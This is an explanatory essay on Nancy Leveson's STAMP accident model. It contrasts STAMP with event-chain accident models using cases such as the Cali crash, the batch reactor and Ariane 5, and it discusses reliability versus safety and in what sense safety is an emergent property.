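# Safety as control in STAMP: emergent properties, enforced constraints and components with goals

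## What STAMP is and the accident models it set out to replace

STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the early 2000s for systems in which machinery, software, operators and managers affect one another. It treats safety as a property of the whole system. Designers, operators, companies and regulators maintain safety by setting limits on how the system may behave and enforcing them, and accidents happen when the enforcement is inadequate. Engineers in aviation, defense and the car industry now widely use a hazard analysis based on the model, according to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026).

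An accident model is a set of assumptions about what accidents have in common. Investigators use one to decide which evidence to collect, designers to decide what to guard against, and risk analysts to decide what to count. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, remarks that people may hold a model without being aware of it. The model still matters, because an investigator who assumes that accidents start with somebody's mistake will look for one, and people depart from written procedures so often that there is nearly always one to find.

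### Losses as chains of events

The older models explain a loss as a sequence in which each event directly causes the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, use the example of an exploding tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under the operating pressure, and flying fragments injure people or wreck equipment. In these models, breaking any link stops the sequence, so an engineer can coat the metal, thicken the wall, lower the pressure as the tank ages, or put up a mesh screen to catch the fragments.

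A fault tree applies much the same idea in reverse. The analyst starts from the loss, works back to what could have caused it, and joins the causes with OR gates (any one of these events is enough) and AND gates (all of them must occur together). AND gates are attractive because they multiply small probabilities. Suppose a gas release requires a valve to leak and an alarm to stay silent, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. But a company that cuts its maintenance budget may leave both the valve and the alarm in disrepair, and then the multiplication is wrong. Leveson objects to probabilistic risk assessment partly because failures that look independent can share a cause higher up in the organization.

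The best-known image of the chain is a row of dominoes, which H. W. Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, introduced in a 1931 book. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) reproduces the labels on the five pieces: social environment and ancestry, fault of person, unsafe act and mechanical or physical hazard, accident, injury. Heinrich admitted that the first piece often falls without bringing down the rest. The psychologist James Reason later compared barriers against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses in the barriers, and an accident happens when they line up. Some holes come from the unsafe acts of front-line workers, others from "latent conditions" such as a management decision made years earlier.

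Leveson and Thomas call failure chains, dominoes and cheese slices "essentially equivalent". Hopkins thinks this misreads Reason, and on the dominoes his argument is stronger. The fall of the first domino is *sufficient* to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model a hole in one slice does nothing to the next, so each failure is *necessary* for the accident but none is sufficient. Reason's inclusion of latent conditions also answers the charge that he ignored organizations. In both images, though, something that should have held gave way. This is a poor fit for accidents in which every part did what its designers specified, unless the analyst counts a flaw in the overall design as a hole.

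### The choice of causes, and the crash at Cali

Leveson's second objection is that, apart from the physical events just before the loss, the analyst has to choose which events go into the chain and where it begins. Investigators may stop at an event because, among other reasons, it is of a familiar kind, they can do something about it, or it does not embarrass anyone important. Sometimes they stop because they cannot trace the causes any further. The Danish risk researcher Jens Rasmussen suggested that this tends to happen when they reach a human being, because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a person.

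Ending the search for an accident's causes too early can allow the accident to happen again. In June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely. Investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended design changes, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, attributed the incident to the baggage handler who had closed the door, and made only a change intended to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

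Analysts also choose how to link events, and Leveson's main example is American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on the night of December 20, 1995. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructs the last minutes. The approach controller offered the crew runway 19, which would save time, and the captain accepted. A minute later the captain asked to fly direct to Rozo, a radio beacon about two miles short of the runway. The controller, who had no radar, answered "affirmative".

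The approach chart identified the Rozo beacon by the letter R. One of the pilots entered R into the flight management system (FMS), the computer that steers the aircraft along a programmed route, and the FMS listed twelve beacons, nearest first. Romeo, in Bogotá, some 132 miles from Cali, was at the top, and Rozo was not on the list. Colombia had assigned the letter R to both beacons, but the rules for navigation databases allowed only one of them to use it. Jeppesen Sanderson, the company that supplied both the charts and the database, had given R to Romeo because Bogotá was the larger city. It had filed Rozo under its full name, so a pilot had to type all four letters to find it.

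The aircraft turned east and descended on that heading for about a minute. When the pilots realized they were off course, they turned back toward the runway, but by then there were mountains in between. The ground proximity warning sounded thirteen seconds before the cockpit recording ended.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson takes two undisputed events, the pilot asking for the Rozo approach and the pilot typing R, and gives seven ways to connect them.

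- The pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path.
- The captain entered the waypoint without the usual verification by the other pilot.
- The identifier on the chart did not match the one in the FMS.
- The FMS gave no feedback that the first beacon on its list was not the closest one with that identifier.
- American Airlines had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers or trained them adequately in the logic of the FMS.
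- Jeppesen Sanderson had not told airlines how its charts and databases differed.
- No single worldwide standard covered the providers of electronic navigation databases.

In 2004 Leveson wrote that each of these "fully explains (according to formal logic)" the sequence. Her later book says only that each could serve as an explanation, which is more accurate. The missing check explains why nobody caught the wrong beacon but not why R called it up, which the mismatch between chart and database explains. That mismatch does not explain the missing check, and either one alone would probably have been harmless. The seven are better read as parts of one explanation, and it is a mistake for an investigator to call any one of them the cause. Leveson concludes that preventing a repeat requires addressing all of them.

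The official investigators listed four probable causes, all concerning the flight crew, in findings that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reproduces. They ranked the naming mismatch lower, as a contributing factor. Leveson sees no principled basis for such a ranking, and it is hard to find one in the findings, which also state that the crew did not know the two Rs meant different beacons. One finding calls the airline's training on the hazards of South American flying adequate, which seems to conflict with the fifth item on Leveson's list. Still, the ranking did not narrow the remedies as it had with the DC-10. Aeronautica Civil urged the FAA to set standards that would make cockpit displays consistent with the charts.

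Some researchers have tried to make the choice of links less personal. Gerdsmeier, Ladkin and Loer (1997) drew the Cali accident as a graph of 59 events and states, joined by "why" and "because", and judged it a better account than the official findings. RVS, the research group at Bielefeld behind the method, tests every link with a counterfactual question: if the supposed cause had not occurred, could the effect still have occurred? Such a graph can include all seven of Leveson's links, and the test gives two analysts something definite to argue about. The test helps less in deciding what goes into the graph. Gerdsmeier and his colleagues took their events and states from the accident report, so their graph depends on what the report selected. Hopkins concedes that every accident has an infinite number of causes without which it would not have happened, and thinks it sensible to concentrate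 on those that somebody can control.

### The control loop

Leveson builds her model on that last idea, control. In STAMP, a loss occurs when the controls on a system do not adequately handle component failures, outside disturbances or unsafe interactions among the parts, and so allow the system to break the limits that keep it safe. The model therefore also covers "system accidents", in which no component fails. The investigator mainly asks which limits the system violated, who or what was supposed to enforce them, and why that enforcement did not work, rather than which event set off the rest.

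The basic unit is a feedback loop. A *controller*, which may be a person, a program or an organization, sends a *control action* to a *controlled process*. The controller receives *feedback* about the state of the process, compares that state with the one it is meant to maintain, and adjusts its next action. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, stresses that this is ordinary engineering. For example, when the pressure gauge on a chemical reactor reads high, the operator opens a valve, the pressure drops, and the gauge shows the drop. Disturbances that no one chose, such as a hot day, also change the pressure. The operator acts on a belief about the state of the reactor, so a broken gauge can lead a careful operator to do the wrong thing.

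The Cali crash fits the control loop fairly well. The pilots were the controllers, entering R was a control action, and the aircraft with its flight computer was the controlled process. The map display supplied feedback. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line ran off the map to the east-northeast before anyone had executed the turn, so a sign of the error was available in time. The display was much less useful after the turn, because it showed no terrain and left out beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them. The crew spent part of their last minutes searching for a beacon they had already passed. In a higher control loop, American Airlines required the second pilot to approve any course change made through the flight management system, but neither pilot followed the rule in the rush to land. An analyst using STAMP would want to know why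 the pilots didn't follow the rule under time pressure, and what the airline could have known about how often crews skipped it.

Leveson and Thomas define a *loss* as any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Death and injury are the obvious cases, but a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information can also qualify. They define a *hazard* as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind happens to carry the gas out to sea. Separating hazards from losses is useful because engineers can do something about the release but can't control the wind. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. An aircraft in flight could crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because an aircraft has to fly to serve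 its purpose.

In the simplest case, a *safety constraint* is a requirement that a hazard not occur. At Cali the hazard was an aircraft too close to terrain, so the constraint is that aircraft must keep a safe distance from terrain. Other constraints specify what must happen once a hazard exists. For example, if a plant releases toxic gas, somebody must detect it and limit the harm.

STAMP still depends on the analyst's judgment. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and they advise drawing its boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. Hopkins gives similar advice for picking causes. If STAMP has an advantage here, it is that the analyst makes this choice at the start, when the people affected can see the list of losses and dispute it.

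### Where the model came from

Leveson drew on systems theory to build STAMP. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener studied feedback and communication in machines and animals, which he called cybernetics, and the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy argued that organisms and other systems that exchange matter and energy with their surroundings need to be studied as wholes. W. Ross Ashby's work on regulation in the 1950s supplied four conditions that any controller must meet, including having a goal. Peter Checkland, a British systems theorist, described a hierarchy in which each level constrains the one below it, and Leveson adopted this idea.

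STAMP draws most directly on the work of Rasmussen, who argued in 1997 that pressure to cut costs moves whole organizations toward the edge of safe operation. With Inge Svedung, he described a hierarchy of control running from government through companies to staff, but still used chains of events to describe what happened at each level. Leveson dropped those chains, extended the idea of control to the machine itself, and added a second hierarchy for the people who design and build it.

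Leveson issued the founding paper as an MIT working paper in May 2002, according to the MIT library record (Leveson, 2002), and the journal *Safety Science* published it in April 2004. The full treatment is *Engineering a Safer World*, which has a 2011 copyright, though Leveson dates it to 2012. The *STPA Handbook* followed in March 2018, and her restatement for the process industry in April 2026. Her tone toward the older models softened somewhat over these years. In the 2004 paper she called for new paradigms, though she granted that event chains work well for simple systems and physical breakdowns. In 2026 she still wanted a paradigm change, but said that the approach extends the old assumptions rather than discarding them.

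STAMP is a model that people apply through methods based on it. The two main ones are System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use before anything has gone wrong to find ways a system could reach a hazardous state, and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), which investigators use after an accident.

Both methods use Leveson and Thomas's definition of a system as a set of components that act together to achieve some common goal. A valve fits this definition easily because it has no goals that could conflict with those of other components. A pilot anxious to land on time or a company trying to cut costs may fit it less well. This raises the question of what must be true of the controlled components for safety to be a matter of control.

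## Why a reliable component can still cause an accident

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties and that a system can have either one without the other. A reliable component always does what its designers specified, which makes it the easiest kind to control. Engineers have long tried to make systems safe by building them from such components. This works fairly well for simple machinery, but Leveson rejects it as a general rule.

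*Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. A *failure* is an inability to perform the intended function, as defined by the specification. A component that meets its specification has therefore not failed, even if damage follows. Whether a component has failed also depends on the conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

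*Safety* is defined as the absence of unacceptable losses, without reference to a specification. An engineer can measure a part's reliability on a test bench, but whether the part contributes to a loss depends on its surroundings. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is more dangerous in the mall.

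### Having one without the other

A chemical plant that delivers its product on schedule while leaking toxins into the neighborhood is reliable but unsafe. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. Leveson criticizes most such calculations for counting only random hardware failures.

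Conversely, a system can be unreliable but safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks may delay trains every week without ever causing a collision. An operator who ignores the written procedure is also unreliable by definition, but operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not suit the situation. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, the operators followed their training, which contributed to the accident.

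Sometimes an engineer has to give up some reliability to get more safety, or the reverse. The best ways to keep a nuclear weapon from detonating accidentally, short of not building it, also make it less likely to detonate when someone wants it to. Leveson's other example is a pressure tank. A stronger tank ruptures less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. This example is less convincing, since a tank that ruptures much less often may still do less harm overall.

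### The batch reactor

Leveson's standard example of an accident with reliable components happened in a chemical reactor in England, and the safety specialist Trevor Kletz described it in 1982. The reactor made its product in batches, using a catalyst to start a reaction that gave off heat. A water-cooled condenser carried the heat away. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water to the condenser.

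The programmers had instructions that, for any fault in the plant, the computer should leave everything it controlled as it was and sound an alarm. This presumably gave the operators time to find the problem before anything else changed. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low while the reaction heated up.

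Too little cooling can quickly become dangerous because, according to the European Commission's Major Accident Hazards Bureau (MAHB), the heat from a reaction can rise exponentially with temperature, while the cooling rises only linearly. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The computer followed its instructions. The water valve stayed where the computer had left it, and the condenser removed as much heat as that amount of water could carry. The relief valve also worked, and the chemicals escaped through it. More reliable versions of these parts would have produced the same release, and a second computer with the same instructions would have frozen the same controls.

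Leveson's conclusion in the 2004 paper that no component failed may be slightly too strong, because she does not say whether the oil was really low. If it was, the gearbox may have had a leak, and if it wasn't, the sensor was faulty. But neither problem alone would have overheated the reactor. The mistake was in an instruction that is safe only when the plant can be left in its current state, which isn't true when a reaction has just started. According to Leveson, nobody had told the software engineers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, a requirement that would have prevented the accident.

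### Ariane 5 and software that does not "fail"

Fourteen years later, another instruction for responding to faults led to the loss of a rocket. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the rocket's first flight, on June 4, 1996, which lasted about forty seconds. Two identical units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine served no purpose after liftoff but kept running. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a value in this routine exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit number that was supposed to hold it.

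The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. The board describes both units as "still healthy" when they shut down. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier had delivered what the customer asked for.

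Leveson argues that it is wrong to say software "fails" in such cases. A pump fails when a seal wears out, but software has no parts to wear out. Software is the design of a machine, separated from the hardware that carries it out, and Leveson asks what it could mean for an abstraction to fail. She calls the "Software Fails" box in many fault trees useless and misleading. An analyst who draws that box still has to find out which commands would be dangerous, and when. The inquiry board also says that software does not fail in the same sense as a mechanical system, though it still writes of "software failures".

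The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how software can do as specified and still destroy a spacecraft. The lander's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. This was normal, but the software engineers knew only that a signal from the legs meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines too early and the craft crashed. A requirement to ignore the sensors above forty meters would have prevented the crash. Some broader evidence also suggests that requirements are the main problem. Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that threatened safety came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

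This argument gives no reason to trust software. Leveson's article *The Therac-25* looks back on a software-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six people in the 1980s. In it, she criticizes engineers who replace hardware safety devices with software because they believe software doesn't fail.

### When backups add risk

Ariane 5 also shows the limits of redundancy, which means carrying spares in case a part breaks down. Suppose a unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down at random during a flight. With an independent spare, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. But if both units share a design error that 1 flight in 10,000 triggers, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10,000, and a third copy would barely reduce it. On Ariane 5, the planned trajectory triggered the error, so the identical spare was no help.

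A backup can also make things worse. When NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, the control software worked perfectly, and all the software problems in flight came from the extra program that managed the two versions. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a near meltdown in 1966 at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

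Spares may also encourage people to take risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, managers relied partly on a second rubber seal, or O-ring, to hold if the first failed in the cold. But the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too. Maintenance can also undo redundancy. A Lockheed L-1011 lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had installed new oil plugs in all three without their O-rings.

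Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy can protect a fairly simple system against random breakdowns, but they object to relying on it when the danger comes from the design.

### Are accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, took the case against added safety devices further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow was concerned with systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects many others, which leaves little time to intervene. He argued that when a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. Adding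 safety devices only makes such accidents more likely, because it makes the system more complex. Perrow concluded that society should not build such systems if their accidents would be catastrophic.

Leveson borrowed the term "system accident" from Perrow, who used it for accidents caused by unexpected combinations of failures. She extended it to include accidents in which nothing fails.

Leveson and colleagues agree that complexity and coupling increase risk, but not that they make accidents inevitable in whole industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Manufacturing was supposed to be much safer, but many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow had admitted that he may have judged how tightly coupled a system was partly by how often it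 had accidents. Leveson and colleagues add that coupling is largely a design choice, since two nuclear plants can use the same physics and have quite different designs.

Their main reply is that Perrow considers only redundancy as a way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong cable. Several of these measures make the system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes the ship sink.

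This is a good answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, though it is a little unfair to Perrow, who did consider radical redesign as an alternative to giving up a technology. It also leaves much of the worry in place. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler designs can "usually" achieve the same basic goals, but that people choose tightly coupled ones because they often do more and are more efficient. If companies keep making that choice, the accidents Perrow predicted will keep happening, even though engineers know how to avoid many of them.

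### High reliability organizations

Other researchers thought Perrow had overlooked organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied US air traffic control, two aircraft carriers, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and called them *high reliability organizations*. They attributed the good records to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and backups for people and equipment. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft. Front-line workers also have a good deal of authority, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

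Leveson and colleagues object that most of these systems are loosely coupled, so studying them cannot show that a tightly coupled system can be safe. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights or send them elsewhere. A sailor can safely call off a landing there because few other aircraft are around, whereas at busy city airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The researchers also picked organizations with good records, which cannot establish that the practices they saw there caused those records.

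The objection risks the same circularity as Perrow's classification if every system with a good record is found to be loosely coupled. Leveson and colleagues partly avoid this by naming features, such as the sectors and the spacing, that anyone can check without looking at the accident record. If they are right, the case studies support both Perrow's warning about tight coupling and Leveson's view that designers can do something about it, since people designed air traffic control to be loosely coupled.

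Part of this disagreement comes from the word "reliable". Roberts used it for organizations that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not, which is closer to what Leveson means by "safe". When an operator breaks a rule to prevent an accident, the researchers also call this reliable, whereas Dulac and colleagues call it "unreliable but safe".

### How much of the dispute is about words

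A reliability engineer could make a similar objection to Leveson's whole distinction. Somebody was supposed to tell the reactor's programmers about the order of the valves and did not, so if the design process counts as a component, a component failed. Le Lann (1996) uses the word "faults" in roughly this way in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*. He thinks the inquiry board was wrong to blame the software, and instead finds faults in how engineers worked out the rocket's requirements and designed its computing system. Likewise, if the owner of the leaking chemical plant writes "release no toxins" into its specification, the plant is unreliable every time it leaks.

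Leveson's own position is close to this. She accepts that a system failure and an accident can be the same thing when safety is the system's only goal. The Surfing Complexity blog post *safe by design* (2020) describes her as always attributing accidents to design error, which differs little from a failure of the design process. She also uses the term "inadequate requirements" too broadly, in a way that favors her view. In the column for Communications of the ACM, she says that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen came from faulty code written to correct, complete and safe requirements. When the code seems to be at fault, she finds inadequate requirements behind it. But after an accident, one can nearly always think of a requirement that would have ruled out the bad code, so it is hard to imagine a case that would count against her.

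People can agree to call a part "reliable" when it meets its written specification, and to call a mistake in the specification a "design error", but still disagree about how to look for danger. Testing a part against its specification will not show that the specification is wrong. The supplier of the Ariane 5 units tested them rigorously, and its environmental tests went beyond what the flight required. But nobody tested the units on the new rocket's trajectory, mainly because the specification did not include that trajectory. The board found that such a test would have exposed the problem.

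The risk from a design error is also much harder to quantify than the risk from a worn part. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from records of past breakdowns. The chance that a design error will cause an accident depends on how often its triggering conditions occur, and nobody can estimate that for an unknown error. Engineers can widen "reliability" to include design errors, but then they can no longer calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. They first have to work out which states the whole system must avoid, which is already the first step in Leveson's approach.

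Leveson goes too far in the first half of her claim that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". The batch reactor shows that reliable parts are not enough, but not that a designer can do without them. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a practitioner with more than thirty years in the reliability field, holds that the two are correlated, though not directly, and nothing in these accidents contradicts that. Unreliable parts are harmless only if the system has a safe state to fall back on. A train can wait at a red signal when a part fails, but an airliner cannot stop in midair.

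## In what sense safety is an emergent property

Leveson calls safety an *emergent property*, one that belongs to a whole system and arises from the interaction of its parts. She uses this idea to explain why a broken part that only delays a train may bring down an airliner, and her case for treating safety as a matter of control rests on it. But "emergent" covers several claims, and one of them would undermine STAMP if it were true of safety.

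### Leveson's argument

Leveson begins with the idea of levels of description, which she takes from Checkland. Some properties exist at one level of a system and have no meaning at the level below. A biologist could eventually explain an apple's shape by what its cells do, but someone describing the cells one by one would not need a word for the apple's shape.

Leveson then argues that safety is a property of this kind, because it depends on how the parts of a system relate to one another and to their surroundings. An engineer who studies a single valve can determine its reliability, but not whether the plant around it is acceptably safe. Pilots may follow the same landing procedure perfectly in two aircraft and be safe in only one of them. Likewise, the safety of a gun depends on whether it is in the desert or the mall. Leveson concludes that nobody can assess the safety of a part in isolation,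 and in the 2004 paper calls statements about the "safety of the valve" meaningless without information about the valve's context. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from the certification company DNV, also says that components do not have the property "safety".

If the danger lies in how parts combine, improving each part will not remove it, so somebody has to control which combinations can occur. Leveson draws on systems theory, in which emergent properties are related to "constraints upon the degree of freedom" of the components. Degrees of freedom are the ways in which components can vary independently. The cells of an apple, for example, hold one another in place, which gives the apple its shape, whereas cells in a loose heap could lie in almost any arrangement. Checkland also thought that constraints imposed from above make a simpler description of the lower level possible.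 When a crossroads has signals, an observer can describe the traffic by saying that cars on one road move while cars on the other wait, instead of following every car.

Treating safety as an emergent property conflicts with the usual way of studying a complicated thing, which is to take it apart. According to Leveson, that works if the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together and if their interactions are simple, without feedback loops. Many physical systems meet these conditions. A gas has too many molecules to study one by one, but they move randomly enough that a physicist can work with averages. Leveson places many modern engineered systems, along with living things and societies, between these two cases because they are too complex to take apart completely and too organized for averages to work.

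The argument is mostly sound, but "meaningless" is too strong. Leveson admits in a footnote that heat or magnetic interference can also affect a component's reliability, but replies that its basic reliability can still be measured in isolation. However, a reliability figure holds only for the conditions in the specification. An engineer could similarly say that a valve is safe in any plant that meets a certain description. That is a meaningful statement about the valve, even though it also describes the plant. The examples show only that no part is safe wherever anyone puts it.

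The conclusion about constraints is also less specific than it sounds, because it is hard to think of a safety measure that would not count as imposing one. Leveson includes physical design, manufacturing procedures, management, regulation and even self-interest among the possible controls. By this definition, a company that replaces a toxic chemical with a harmless one has imposed a constraint.

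### Two valves

A simplified version of the batch reactor shows what kind of property safety is. Suppose the reactor has one valve for the catalyst and one for the cooling water, each either open or closed.

| Catalyst valve | Water valve | What happens | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | The plant is idle | No |
| Closed | Open | Water runs to no purpose | No |
| Open | Open | The reaction runs and the water cools it | No |
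| Open | Closed | The reaction heats up without cooling | Yes |

Every position of either valve occurs in at least one safe state, so an inspector looking at only one valve would find no position to forbid. The hazard is the combination of an open catalyst valve and a closed water valve. The safety constraint requires the water valve to be open whenever the catalyst valve is open, which leaves three of the four possible states. Each valve can still take both positions, but the two can no longer vary independently.

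Separate lists of permitted positions for each valve would not give the same result, because they permit every combination of the positions on them, including the hazardous one if both valves keep both positions. The designer could rule out that combination by keeping the catalyst valve closed forever, which would end production, or by leaving the water on forever, which would work but waste water. So a rule for one part can sometimes secure the safety of the whole, but the designer would still have to consider both valves to know that it was the right rule. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, define emergent and composable behavior mathematically and identify special cases in which it is useful to divide a system's safety goal partially among its components.

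An engineer can write out the whole table for two valves. Ten such valves have 1,024 joint states, and thirty have more than a billion. The order and timing of the movements matter too, so the real table is much larger. The table's size is one practical reason engineers miss dangerous combinations, even ones they would easily understand once somebody pointed them out.

### Relational, weakly emergent and strongly emergent

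The valve example supports the claim that safety is *relational*, meaning that whether a part contributes to a loss depends on what surrounds it. This claim is modest, since many ordinary properties are relational, such as being the tallest person in the room.

Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, uses "nominal emergence" for the similarly modest idea that wholes have kinds of properties their parts cannot have. A circle has a shape, for example, but the points that make it up do not. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, remarks that on such a definition even file cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties. The gun fits this idea less neatly than the valves do, because it is the same whole object in both places. The article *Emergence* in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, an online reference for engineers, reports that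 a researcher named Ryan ties emergence to scope instead of to levels in a hierarchy. That suits the gun better, because the danger appears when the observer widens the view to include the crowd.

*Weak emergence* is a stronger claim. Bedau introduced it in *Weak Emergence* (1997), and he later defined a property of a whole as weakly emergent if one can derive it from all the facts about the parts and their interactions, but only by simulating those interactions step by step. Being a circle does not qualify, because anyone who knows that all the points are equally far from a center can conclude at once that they form a circle. Bedau calls such a property merely "resultant".

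Bedau's main example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and stops growing after 1,103 steps. The rules and the starting pattern fully determine this, but Bedau holds that the only way to find it out, even with a faster computer, is to run the steps. He also accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees, since some properties have shortcuts in principle that nobody can use in practice.

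Chalmers defines weak emergence more loosely, as a high-level fact that is *unexpected* given the principles at the lower level. Whether a fact is weakly emergent then depends partly on the observer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, which defends a form of weak emergence, reports that critics have made a similar objection to Bedau's version, that it concerns only what people can know and not how things are.

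A property is *strongly emergent*, in Chalmers's sense, if nobody could deduce it from the lower-level facts even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* quotes a similar test that C. D. Broad set in 1925. Under Broad's test, the parts and their arrangement fully determine the property, but complete knowledge of the parts, in isolation and in other wholes, would not be enough to deduce it. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. He argues that a being with unlimited powers of deduction who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could work out the rest, including chemistry, biology and economics. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in current science.

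### What STAMP needs

STAMP would not work if safety were strongly emergent. If the danger of running the catalyst without water did not follow even in principle from facts about the catalyst, the water and the reactor, no analyst could find it before an accident or know which constraint to impose. In fact the reactor fails Broad's test, because a chemist who had seen the reaction in a laboratory flask, and knew how much heat the condenser removes at a given flow, could have predicted the overheating.

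Leveson does not seem to make the strong claim that a system's lower levels cannot explain its emergent properties. Her 2004 paper refers to "emergent or irreducible properties", but the philosopher Daniel Little points out in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* that she does not mean "irreducible" as philosophers of science usually do, since she thinks the lower levels can explain the higher ones. She is clearer in an unpublished paper, quoted in Surfing Complexity, where she writes that the design of an engineered system is known and that "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior."

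STAMP defines a loss by what people find unacceptable, and we can't learn from studying a plant's valves that people object to being poisoned. If Chalmers is right about consciousness, we can't learn from physics alone what being poisoned feels like either. But an analyst using STAMP starts by asking people which losses they want to avoid. Whether the plant can reach a state that leads to one of those losses is then an ordinary engineering question.

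In *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes try to establish strong emergence from the result that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Even if the argument succeeds, it should not trouble a reactor designer much, because the result concerns all possible programs, and engineers can choose to write a controller simple enough to check.

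STAMP's standard examples do not show that it needs weak emergence, at least in Bedau's sense. The two-valve hazard is resultant, because one can read it off a four-row table. The gun and the landing procedure are no harder to work out. Anyone who knew that the Mars Polar Lander's legs gave a false signal as they unfolded, and that its software shut down the engines on that signal, could have predicted the accident without a simulation. Such accidents surprised the engineers, so they are weakly emergent in Chalmers's looser sense, but that mainly reflects what the engineers knew.

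In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, suspects that emergence is "more glitter than substance" and attributes the failures that people call emergent to ignorance. Traffic jams, for example, look emergent until someone adds a rule to the model that faster cars stuck behind slower ones have to brake. The jams then follow from how people drive. If emergence is only ignorance, a hazard stops being emergent once somebody explains it. The relational claim does not have this weakness, because the batch reactor's catalyst valve is still safe only when the water is on, even though the reactor is now well understood.

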